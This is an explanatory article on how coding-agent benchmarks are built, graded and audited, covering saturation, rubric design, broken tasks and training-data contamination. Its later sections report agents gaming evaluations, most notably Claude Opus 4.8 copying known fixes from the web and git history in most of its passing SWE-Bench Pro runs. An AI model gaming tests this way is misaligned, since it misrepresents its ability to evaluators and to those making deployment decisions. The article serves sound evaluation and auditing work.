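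A team moves a task from the capability suite to the regression suite when the agent passes it reliably. One pass is weak evidence of reliability, and even five in a row can mislead, because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time will pass all five trials 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Suppose the team with 100 tasks, whose agent solved 60, runs each task four more times, and 45 of those 60 pass every time. Moving those 45 to the regression suite leaves 55 tasks in the capability suite. The agent solved 15 of them in the first run, so its capability score falls from 60% to 27% although the agent has not changed. The team then has to start a new record of capability scores.

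Terminal-Bench applies a stricter rule for a different purpose, which is to remove tasks that no longer distinguish between models. Its maintainers call a task saturated when every model in the latest generation of every family solves it in all five trials. Version 4.0 dropped two such tasks. A product team should usually keep them for regression testing, because its next prompt change could break something that every current model can do.

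### Saturation

A suite is saturated when agents solve nearly every task that can be solved. The score becomes misleading well before it reaches 100%. Suppose 5 tasks in a suite of 100 are faulty and impossible to pass. An agent that solves 40 tasks fails 55 solvable ones, so a new version that halves those failures gains 27.5 points. An agent that already solves 90 fails only 5 solvable ones, so halving its failures adds 2.5 points, which the team could easily mistake for luck.

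Scores can also stay flat because the tasks are of the wrong kind. Qodo, a startup that makes code review tools, was at first unimpressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. According to Anthropic, Qodo's one-shot tests didn't capture the model's gains on longer, more complex work, which became visible once Qodo built an evaluation for agents. Anthropic has an obvious interest in promoting its own model, but the example is still useful because harder one-shot questions might not have helped Qodo at all.

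METR has had to keep finding longer tasks. It reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. This was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, in a report whose title describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure", METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Measuring a horizon that long requires tasks that take skilled people several days, and ideally some people to do them for comparison. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, so doubling the length of the tasks gains an evaluator only about that much time. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models already usually match or beat the skilled people it tested. The work that remains difficult is largely the open-ended kind discussed earlier.

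Cursor has responded by repeatedly replacing its tasks. CursorBench 3.0 covered editing, refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and bug fixes. Later versions added planning, code review and the use of advanced tools, and version 4.0 added long problems such as investigations and managing running jobs. In the current version, 4.1, Cursor changed the instruction-following problems and gave agents more time. Gemini 4 Neon leads it with 65.4%. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 61.3% at its highest effort setting, the same figure Cursor reported for its own Composer 2 on an earlier version in March 2026. These two scores are not comparable, because the tasks changed in between.

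### Work that builds on earlier work

Even a long task usually starts from a clean project and ends with one grade, but in real projects an agent soon has to work on code it wrote itself. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. The agent writes a program from scratch, and at each later checkpoint it receives a new specification and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation. In one problem it builds a tool that searches Python files. The second checkpoint adds two more languages, the third adds searches by code structure, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds three further languages. An agent that assumed Python throughout the first version would have to rewrite much of it at the second checkpoint. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses its own design.

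No model finished a whole problem. GPT-5.5, the best of 15, passed all the tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. The hidden tests include edge cases that the agent has to infer, which goes against the rule of stating everything the grader checks. On the core tests alone, which cover behaviour that the specification mentions or shows, GPT-5.5 passed 66.8% of checkpoints. The stricter measure is useful for comparing agents but probably exaggerates how often a user would be disappointed.

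Orlanski and colleagues also measured "structural erosion", the share of a program's complexity that sits in overly complicated functions. They weight each function by its number of independent paths multiplied by the square root of its length in lines, then divide the weight of the functions with more than ten paths by the total. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of cases in 473 human-maintained Python projects. It averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in the human projects. They also report that agents' code erodes about five times faster per step, but this is a weaker comparison, since a checkpoint adds a whole feature and a human commit may change only a few lines. When they told GPT-5.5 to avoid common bad habits, its erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints it fully passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%, so a team that measured only one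 of these would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the prompt.

None of this establishes that messy code causes later failures. *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by replacing the agent's earlier code with a reference solution. It has 26 tasks with a total of 227 rounds, in which later requests extend, correct or contradict earlier ones. In the main test, the agent keeps its files and its conversation, and its attempt ends at the first failed round. A round counts as solved if any of four attempts gets through it. In the second test, the agent gets one try at each round, starting from the reference solution to all the earlier rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest from the reference code, with 78.9%, but only 44.0% when it had to continue its own work. Opus 4.7 scored highest in the main test, with 54.0%. Most agents scored between 22 and 40 points higher when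 they started from the reference code.

Shen and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the state of the agents' own code, but some of the gap follows from the scoring. An agent with a 55% chance of passing each round would pass five in a row only 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), even if its earlier code never caused it trouble. The researchers classified the rounds that agents attempted and failed, and the main cause was a missed requirement in 87% to 90% of them. Regressions became a noticeable cause mainly for the strongest agents in later rounds, where they accounted for 18.2% of failures. The benchmark does show that an agent's skill at single requests is a poor guide to how far it will get through a series.

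Real users don't stop after the first failure. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tells the agent which stated requirements it failed and lets it continue. With that help and newer models, the strongest of 12 models completed 72.1% of 61 tasks. Across all the models, though, agents recovered from only 15.4% of failed stages within two corrections.

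A team can build a small version of such a test from its own history. The team picks three successive requests for the same feature, gives the agent the first, and then has it build on its own code for the second and third. The original tests may need rewriting to check only outward behaviour, because tests that call the human developers' internal functions would fail on any other design.

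## Grading the work: tests, rubrics and reviewers

A false negative occurs when a grader rejects a correct solution, and a false positive when it accepts a wrong one. Stricter graders tend to produce fewer false positives but more false negatives, and no single kind of grader keeps both low on every task.

### Kinds of grader

Tests are the usual starting point because a computer can run what a coding agent produces. They are fast and cheap to run, and a failed test often helps locate the fault. But they miss any error their author didn't think of, and they can be too narrow. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one specific change, rather than to set a standard that any correct solution could meet.

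Static checks examine code without running it. A linter looks for style violations and suspicious constructions, a type checker for values of the wrong kind, and a security scanner for known dangerous patterns. These tools cover lines that no test executes, but code that passes them can still do the wrong thing. In the login task, a scanner might catch a password written into the source code but miss the fault that lets people log in without a password.

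When the product isn't mainly code, a grader can inspect the final state of the environment, such as the contents of a database or whether a service is running. This works well if the check covers everything that matters. A check that looks only for a new flight reservation would pass an agent that made the reservation but also deleted three others.

A model judge is a language model that scores the agent's work against a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. It can answer questions that a script can't, such as whether a change follows the project's conventions. It costs more than a test, and its verdict can vary from run to run. Anthropic warns that vague rubrics produce inconsistent judgements. "Does the change reuse the existing date parser?" is a better question than "Is the code good?" because two readers would probably agree on the answer. Anthropic also suggests using a separate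 judge for each quality and letting each judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, so that it doesn't invent a verdict.

Some products have to be used before anyone can judge them. In Cognition's dashboard task from 2024, an evaluator agent logged in through a browser and checked, among other things, that there were more than five graphs and that a power gauge read within 10% of 170 kilowatts. It then checked that the data arrived through Prometheus, a program that collects measurements from running systems. Devin could install Prometheus in several valid ways, and it would have been hard to write a fixed script that covered them all. The evaluator could instead read the logs and search for the configuration file. Evaluator agents can make mistakes, so Cognition averaged the scores over several evaluator runs as well as several attempts by Devin.

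Evaluators check the other graders against human judgment, and human reviewers are the best choice when nobody has yet worked out what a good result looks like. But they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other. Anthropic advises using deterministic graders where possible, models where necessary and people sparingly.

### Grading the result or the steps

Suppose the grader for the login task required the agent to open the password file, edit it and run the tests, in that order. An agent that saw the fault in its search results and fixed it from the command line would fail even though its repair was correct. Anthropic has found such checks too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't anticipate. Required steps are also a poor target for training, because an agent could learn to run the tests every time and ignore the results.

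Grading the result is safer, but the task's author still has to foresee the range of good results. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in the τ²-bench benchmark because it found a loophole in the airline's policy. According to Anthropic, its solution was better for the user than the expected one.

An agent's steps matter when they cause harm or invalidate the trial. Graders can't tell from the final code whether the agent worked out a fix or copied it from the internet. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports that Cognition's benchmark permits ordinary internet use but gives a score of zero to runs flagged for consulting sources that contain the solution. A reasonable rule is to penalize forbidden steps and leave the agent free to choose the others. A team can still record turns and tokens, since users pay for them, without counting them in the grade.

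The evaluation harness can also keep some bad steps from affecting the grade. Terminal-Bench does this by grading in a second container. *DeepSWE v1.1*, the notes for a recent coding benchmark, describes a similar setup that carries over only the changes the agent committed.

### Passing the tests and getting merged

SWE-bench takes its tests from real pull requests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines whether maintainers would accept the patches (sets of code changes) that pass those tests. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 agent-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The agents ran five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

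The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they would in a normal review, and METR didn't tell them which patches came from AI. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave the main reason for any rejection. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the agents' merge rates by this baseline, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%.

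After this adjustment, the merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that agents passed the tests in about 58% of attempts and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. In relative terms, the adjusted merge rate is therefore about 42% lower than the test score, rather than 24% lower. This roughly matches METR's summary that maintainers would reject about half of the passing patches.

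Some rejected patches were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Others failed to fix the issue or broke other code, which are faults that SWE-bench's tests are supposed to catch. Claude Opus 4's merge rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of its failures were less serious because the patches passed the tests and fell short only on code quality.

METR claims that people who read a SWE-bench score as the share of real issues an agent can resolve will overestimate how useful the agent is. It doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. METR also cautions that each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually gets review comments and revises the patch.

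The study has other limits. METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents. The maintainers may also have recognised old patches from their own projects, which would have helped the humans. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, and a small check found a wrongly rejected patch in only 1 of 27 issues. The newest model in the study is now more than a year old, and METR found only weak evidence about whether the gap was growing, so the size of the gap for current agents is unknown.

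### How FrontierCode grades a change

Lu and colleagues cite METR's findings as one reason for building FrontierCode, which Cognition released in June 2026. They wanted the grader to apply the maintainers' standards without needing a maintainer for every trial. Each task has a rubric that combines several methods.

| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| Does the change solve the problem? | Hidden tests, which a model may adapt to the agent's design |
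| Does the project still build, work and meet its style rules? | Commands that must finish without an error |
| Do the agent's own tests detect the problem? | A run of those tests on the unfixed code, where they must fail |
| Does the change stay within its proper scope? | Limits on the files, the number of lines and the parts of a file that may change |
| Is the code readable and consistent with the project? | A model judge with a written criterion |

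Each rubric item is either a blocker or a non-blocker. A blocker covers a flaw that would make the maintainer refuse to merge the change, such as a wrong result or an unacceptable loss of speed. Non-blockers cover qualities such as readability that wouldn't necessarily stop a merge. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise it passes, and its score is the weighted share of all the items it satisfies.

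Suppose a rubric has blockers worth six points in total and four non-blockers worth one point each. A solution that satisfies every blocker and two non-blockers scores 0.8. A solution that misses only a one-point blocker scores zero, although it has earned nine of the ten points. This scoring rule resembles a real merge decision, but it hides progress. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components, and METR's comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 shows what an all-or-nothing measure can miss. A team can report the strict score and also track each criterion separately.

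#### Running the agent's tests on the unfixed code

Agents often write tests along with a fix, and a careless test can pass whether or not the fix works. FrontierCode therefore runs the agent's tests on the original code. If they pass, they don't detect the problem the agent was supposed to fix. SWE-bench used a similar check to select its tasks.

A test that fails on the old code must also pass on the repaired code, because a test that always fails would meet the first condition. Even a test that meets both conditions may have failed on the old code only because it calls a function that didn't exist yet. This method is least suitable for refactoring, where a good test of the program's behaviour should pass both before and after the change.

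#### Limits on scope

A user who asks for a fix to a date parser usually doesn't want 40 other files reformatted. FrontierCode can list files that an agent may change, must not change or must delete. It can also cap the number of changed lines or files, and have a model check that the edits stay within a particular function. The file lists and caps take little compute to check and give the same answer every time. But the task's author has to know how large a good solution can be, and a tight cap could reject a longer but cleaner one.

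#### Adapting tests to a different design

An open-ended task may not specify a function's name or the wording of an error message. If the hidden test expects `parse_date` and the agent called its function `read_date`, the test fails for a trivial reason. Lu and colleagues built mutagent, a tool that uses a language model to edit the tests or the surrounding code to match the agent's choices before the tests run. Because the verdict still comes from running the code, this is more reliable than asking a model whether the solution looks right. But if the model edits the expected result as well as the function's name, a wrong solution can pass.

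### The LOG_WARNING task

The FrontierCode task about warnings comes from jsonschema, a C++ program. Every warning must go through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, which must add the prefix "warning:" automatically. The function must write to standard error, the output channel programs use to report problems, whether or not the user has asked for detailed messages. The project's guidelines also tell the agent to run the formatter and to add tests unless existing ones already cover the change.

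An agent can find most of the warnings by searching the code for "warning:". The difficulty comes from warnings that run over several lines. If the agent called `LOG_WARNING()` separately for each line, the prefix would appear on every line. The maintainers' solution is to call it once and attach all the lines to that call:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";
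```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently split the message instead:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

The two versions would behave differently only if the maintainers later changed `LOG_WARNING()`, for example to write to a file. A blocker requires the single call, so Opus 4.8 fails the task even if it does everything else correctly. A person or a model reading the change can check for that call.

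This check seems fair to the agent, though that is less obvious. The instruction requires the new function in every warning message, and a two-line message is still one message. But the instruction never mentions multi-line warnings, and a good task should state everything the grader checks. Some experienced programmers would probably accept Opus's version and mention the problem in a comment.

Cognition went further in this direction with FrontierCode 2.0, released in October 2026. It has 43% more blocking criteria and a new emphasis on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that an agent can infer from the instruction and the existing code. For example, if the user reports a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in a parallel part, the agent should fix both. This standard is closer to what users want from an autonomous agent, but it makes the grades depend more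 on what the grader's author considers obvious.

### Testing the grader

A grader, whether it is software or a set of instructions to a model, can have bugs. FrontierCode's task writers look for them by writing solutions whose correct verdict they already know.

The author first plays a lazy or hostile programmer and tries to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution. Cognition also asks Devin to look for ways to exploit the rubric. In the LOG_WARNING task, an obvious cheat would be to convert only the warnings that existing tests cover. If this passes, the author needs a stricter check.

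The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference solution. If the grader rejects it, the rubric is too rigid. This second check is easy to neglect, because a wrongly rejected solution looks just like a failure by the agent unless somebody reads it.

Authors also write four different solutions aimed at a range of scores from 0 to 100% and check that the rubric separates them, because neither previous exercise shows whether work scored 0.8 is better than work scored 0.5. If a mediocre solution and an excellent one both scored 0.9, the author would need to change the weights or add criteria. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher then review each task. Researchers also solve a random subset of the tasks themselves to see whether the instructions are clear and the grading is fair.

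The reference solution needs testing too. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, it differs from the change the project merged, up from 60% in the first version. In its reviews, Cognition often found subtle cases that the merged code handled badly. In one task, an auditing agent found a security vulnerability in the merged code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. A benchmark that assumes merged code is correct would miss such faults.

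#### Cognition's 81% figure

Lu and colleagues say that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from the generation they want to replace. Elsewhere they apply the 81% to all misclassifications, which would include false negatives, and compare FrontierCode with "other leading benchmarks". The figure almost certainly refers only to false positives, since the post describes it that way twice and Scott Wu of Cognition announced the benchmark as having about 80% fewer false positives.

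The figure is a relative reduction. If SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted 10% of wrong solutions, FrontierCode's graders would accept 1.9%. The figure also doesn't measure how often FrontierCode rejects good work, which is a particular concern for a benchmark with many blockers. If a task had ten blockers and each independently rejected 2% of good solutions, a good solution would fail 18% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18). With 14 blockers, an increase about as large as the one in version 2.0, it would fail 25% of the time.

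#### Checking a model judge against people

The usual way to check a model judge is to have people label a set of real solutions and compare the judge's verdicts with theirs. A few trick solutions aren't enough, because the judge may handle those correctly and still be unreliable on ordinary work. In 2024, Cognition used labeled sets to measure its evaluator agents' precision (the share of accepted solutions that deserved acceptance) and recall (the share of good solutions that were accepted).

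Suppose experts label 100 solutions and consider 60 of them good. The judge accepts 63, of which 54 are good, so its precision is 86% and its recall is 90%. It also accepts 9 of the 40 bad solutions, a false positive rate of 22.5%. The judge agrees with the experts on 85 of the 100 solutions, but a judge that accepted everything would agree on 60, so the agreement rate alone can make a lenient judge look better than it is.

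Cognition also had people keep reviewing the evidence behind the verdicts, such as a screenshot of the finished dashboard. This is much quicker than regrading the whole task. A wrong verdict is easier to find when the judge has to include its evidence.

Leniency is the main error to look for in a model judge. Faros AI, a vendor, uses model judges to score replays of companies' past engineering work, where tests usually can't run. Faros checked its judge by scoring several hundred patches from about 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and looking for high scores on patches that had failed the tests. Such a disagreement can also come from a faulty test. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports an audit by the company Datacurve in which SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions. That audit relied on a model judge too, so a person still has to read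 the cases where the judge and the tests disagree.

A judge that searches transcripts for cheating needs a different balance. NIST, the US standards agency, found it useful to begin with "overzealous" reviewers that flagged too much. Its staff then read the flagged cases by hand and refined the rubric. This let them remove false alarms, but they would never have seen a kind of cheating that the reviewers didn't flag.

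### Rubrics and personal taste

All of this assumes that the human labels are right. Critics can object that a rubric turns the preferences of a few people into a score that looks objective. Just over 20 developers built the first FrontierCode, and each task's author decides which faults are blockers and how much everything else counts. Another maintainer might have merged Opus 4.8's logging change.

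METR's study partly supports this objection. The maintainers wanted changes to about a third of the human patches their own projects had merged. The adjusted gap between tests and reviewers was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so it is unclear whether the project has high standards or METR happened to recruit a strict maintainer.

Cognition's answer is that maintainers "define what 'mergeable' means in their repo". The benchmark is partly meant to measure whether code suits their taste, because they won't merge code they dislike. This is a good answer for an agent that will work on those projects, but it is weaker support for general claims about which model writes the best code, since other maintainers could rank the models differently.

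Taste also accounts for only part of METR's gap. In a second analysis, METR counted a patch as successful if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met. The unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 points to 23.8. So about a third of the gap came from patches that were nearly good enough, where personal preference probably matters most. The rest came from patches that the maintainers thought needed more work.

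A team writing rubrics for its own agent can measure how often its reviewers disagree by having two of them separately grade 20 of the agent's solutions against the same criteria. If the reviewers usually agree on a criterion, it can serve as a blocker. If they don't, the team should reword it, make it a non-blocker with a low weight, or drop it, because a model judge is unlikely to apply a criterion consistently when the people who wrote it can't.

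## Finding broken tasks and leaked answers

Task authors who test a grader with their own solutions can check only the cases they think of. Capable agents approach tasks in ways nobody planned for, so many faults are found only when somebody studies what the agents did. Some tests reject good work or accept bad work. In other tasks the tests are sound, but the agent already knew the answer or looked it up.

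### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by cleaning up SWE-bench. It had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. By early 2026, the best score had risen only six points in six months, to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit that followed. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and another team rechecked any problem they found. The auditors concluded that 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

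In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't mention. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution with a different function name fails before any test runs. OpenAI's review in 2024 was meant to remove such tasks, but it missed this one. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that the description left out. For one mathematical task, the original programmer had fixed three issues in a single pull request, and the tests cover all three even though the description covers only one.

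The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with, and amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no agent could fairly pass any of those 82 and the other 418 were sound, the highest score an agent could fairly earn would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. SWE-bench's original creators put the ceiling higher, between 87% and 95%, according to Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, an interview with two OpenAI researchers. One of the researchers, Olivia Watkins, said the careful 2024 review missed so much because it is much easier to see what is wrong with a task when you can compare it with a very smart agent's best attempt.

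### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark from Scale AI. Watkins said Pro's tasks were harder, more varied and less contaminated. Correct work can still fail a benchmark with these advantages. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July, after a second audit.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the 731 tasks in Pro's public set. An automated filter first checked each task's instructions, its tests and several models' attempts at it, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways.

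In the agent review, investigator agents based on Codex could open the project, run its tests and study failed attempts. This let them distinguish ambiguity that a programmer can settle by reading nearby code from requirements that nobody could have guessed. After several independent investigations of each task, a researcher read the summaries and decided whether the task was broken. The review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

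In the human review, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task. They formed their own view from the description, the tests and the reference solution before reading the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%.

Most of the faults belonged to one of four types:

- **Overly strict tests** enforce implementation details that the prompt doesn't specify, as in the `get_annotation` task.
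- **Underspecified prompts** omit a requirement that the hidden tests enforce and that an agent couldn't reasonably infer.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- **Misleading prompts** point the agent toward the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

Low-coverage tests raise scores, while the other three faults lower them. The reviews differed mainly on these tests. Low coverage was the fault the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent review chose it for 4.1%. Such tests may be easy to overlook because they leave no failure to investigate. Neither review examined the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher than either review found.

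The best model had by then scored 80.3% on Pro. If 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, an agent that passed only the sound ones would score about 70% at most, so at least ten points must have come from tasks that OpenAI considers broken. Low-coverage tests can explain some of that, and lucky guesses about unstated requirements or prior knowledge of the answers could explain more.

OpenAI uses coding scores to help decide whether a model is safe to deploy, so a faulty benchmark could distort those decisions as well as leaderboard rankings. The company attributes the faults to the tasks' origin in issues and pull requests. Programmers write these for colleagues who can ask questions, and the description, the code and the tests often don't match. OpenAI now hopes experienced developers will write new benchmarks specifically for testing models.

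Writing tasks from scratch doesn't reliably prevent underspecified prompts. DeepSWE's prompts were written for the benchmark and reviewed, but *TestJack* (2026), a study of automated benchmark audits, classes 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks as underspecified. It counts a task as underspecified if the prompt leaves out at least one requirement that most of the models that pass the task ignore.

### How many tasks are broken?

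Auditors of SWE-Bench Pro have reached very different counts of broken tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) revises the benchmark. Its creators had a model compare each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution, without running anything, and a person reviewed the results. They also ran four combinations of model and harness on every task and had another model judge whether the agent or the task caused each failure. The two audits flagged 200 tasks, 39 of them found only through the agent runs. In the end, the creators repaired 391 tasks and dropped 89, together 66% of the original 731. A separate revision, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, started from 119 publicly reported problem tasks and changed 102.

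Part of this spread must come from different standards. Someone revising a benchmark may clarify a slightly vague sentence even if the task isn't bad enough to call broken. The share of tasks reported as "broken" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the auditors defined the word.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a stricter audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training agents. Two models checked the tasks and had to support every reported error with more than an opinion. To show that a test was too strict, a model had to write an alternative fix and run the tests to confirm that they rejected it. By this standard, 1,091 of 2,265 tasks had tests that rejected a valid solution, and both models confirmed 963 of those. A model still judges whether the alternative fix is reasonable, but anyone who doubts a verdict can read the fix and run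 it.

Most of these audits look for good work that the tests reject, but tests that accept bad work can matter just as much for comparisons between agents. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) summarizes SWE-ABS, a project whose researchers wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on the top 30 submissions on its leaderboard. The new tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted, and all 30 submissions changed rank.

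### CORE-Bench before and after repair

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published scientific papers from the papers' code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on it and later 95%. Anthropic explains the increase mainly by faulty tasks and grading, and briefly mentions a less restrictive harness. But the benchmark team's breakdown in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* shows that most of the gain came from the harness.

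The team had tested every model in its own standard harness, CORE-Agent. When Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code instead, its score rose from 42% to 78% with the grading unchanged. Corrections to the grading then added 17 points.

One of the grading faults came from a precaution. The team had run each paper's code three times by hand and accepted any answer within a range calculated from the three results. When all three results were identical, the range had no width, so the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that answered 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991. Other tasks had instructions with more than one valid reading. The team checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand, accepted eight that the grader had rejected, and removed one task because its dataset was no longer online. When the team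 built the benchmark, the best agents scored about 20%, and few got far enough to run into these problems.

The choice of harness also reversed the ranking of two models. In CORE-Agent, the older Opus 4.1 beat Opus 4.5 by 51% to 42%, but in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 won by 78% to 42%.

Opus 4.5 in Claude Code is the only agent on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard with a manually corrected score, so its 95% isn't directly comparable with the other scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same harness has 62%, and some of its rejected answers may also have been right. A fair comparison uses the old grading for both, which gives Opus 4.5 78% and Sonnet 4.5 62%.

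### METR's misconfigured tasks

Some tasks in METR's time-horizon suite asked the agent to reach a stated score, but the grader required a higher one. For example, if an agent is told to make a program reach 90 points and the grader accepts only scores above 90, the agent fails if it stops at 90 as instructed and passes if it ignores the target and keeps going. According to Anthropic, this penalized models such as Claude for following instructions. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the mismatch is a fault whichever model it favours.

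METR (2026) published a revised suite in January, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53. METR says it generally removed or changed tasks because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors or they were easy to cheat on. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, so the ratio between them grew from about 16 to about 59. The estimated doubling time for time horizons since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

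Repairs can't account for all of these shifts, because METR added many tasks at the same time and results vary between runs. Most of the new estimates fall within the wide margins of error of the old ones. But comparing the old figure for GPT-4 with the new one for GPT-5 would give a ratio of about 25, which neither suite supports.

### Answers learned in training

A benchmark is contaminated when its tasks or answers are in a model's training data. OpenAI became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the task description does not specify. In its written reasoning, the model correctly stated that Django had added `edit_only` in around version 4.1, which it could not have worked out from the task.

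OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and its own GPT-5.2 had memorized about the tasks. GPT-5 was given each task's description, fix and tests, and had 15 turns to question each model. A judge model rated the answers, and a second judge checked that GPT-5's prompts hadn't revealed the solution. All three models reproduced the human fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

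The method can show that a model has seen a task, but not how many points the model gained from having seen it, because it might have solved the task anyway. The effect is clearest where the tests are also unfair. For example, a model that remembers the name `get_annotation` passes tests that a better programmer would fail without knowing the name.

Benchmark publishers often include a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers filter the benchmark's files out of their training data. This does little to protect tasks taken from public code. In the Latent Space interview, Mia Glaese of OpenAI pointed out that ordinary repositories contain no such marker, so the original fix stays in the training data even if a developer removes every copy of the benchmark.

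In February, OpenAI found only rare and milder signs of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model could recite a complete fix. The problem seems to have grown since then, or at least become more visible. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) notes that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April, it attached a warning to the model's Pro score saying that labs had seen evidence of memorization. Anthropic included a similar footnote about Pro and two other versions of SWE-bench when it released Claude Opus 4.7.

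### Answers found during a run

An agent can recall a fix it memorized in training or look it up during the task. An evaluator has to deal with these separately, because neither keeping the task out of the training data nor cutting off the internet addresses both.

Cursor measured how often agents look up the answers to SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the company had an auditing agent read the transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on all 731 tasks. The auditor didn't know which attempts had passed. It concluded that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the known fix instead of deriving it. In 57% of all attempts, the agent found the merged change or the corrected file on the public web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the git history, because its copy of the project included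 changes made after the bug was reported.

Cursor then ran the benchmark again without these sources. It replaced the project's history with a single entry and blocked internet access except to package registries. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one percentage point.

Retrieved fixes account for 63% of Opus 4.8's score, or about 55 of its 87.1 points, but it lost only 14 points when it couldn't retrieve them. It could apparently solve roughly three-quarters of those tasks by itself. The restrictions also block legitimate help, such as online documentation, and losing that help may explain some of the drop. Opus 4.6 lost very little under the same restrictions, which suggests that this effect is small, though newer models may depend more on documentation.

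Cursor got similar results on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, and there the comparisons between models changed as well.

| Model | Open access | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (highest effort) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| Opus 4.6 (highest effort) | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by almost 15 points with open access but by only six with restrictions, so more than half of the apparent progress between them disappears. Restrictions also move Composer 2.5 from about three points ahead of Opus 4.6 to more than four behind. GPT models generally lose less than the newer Claude models, so the habit doesn't simply grow with ability.

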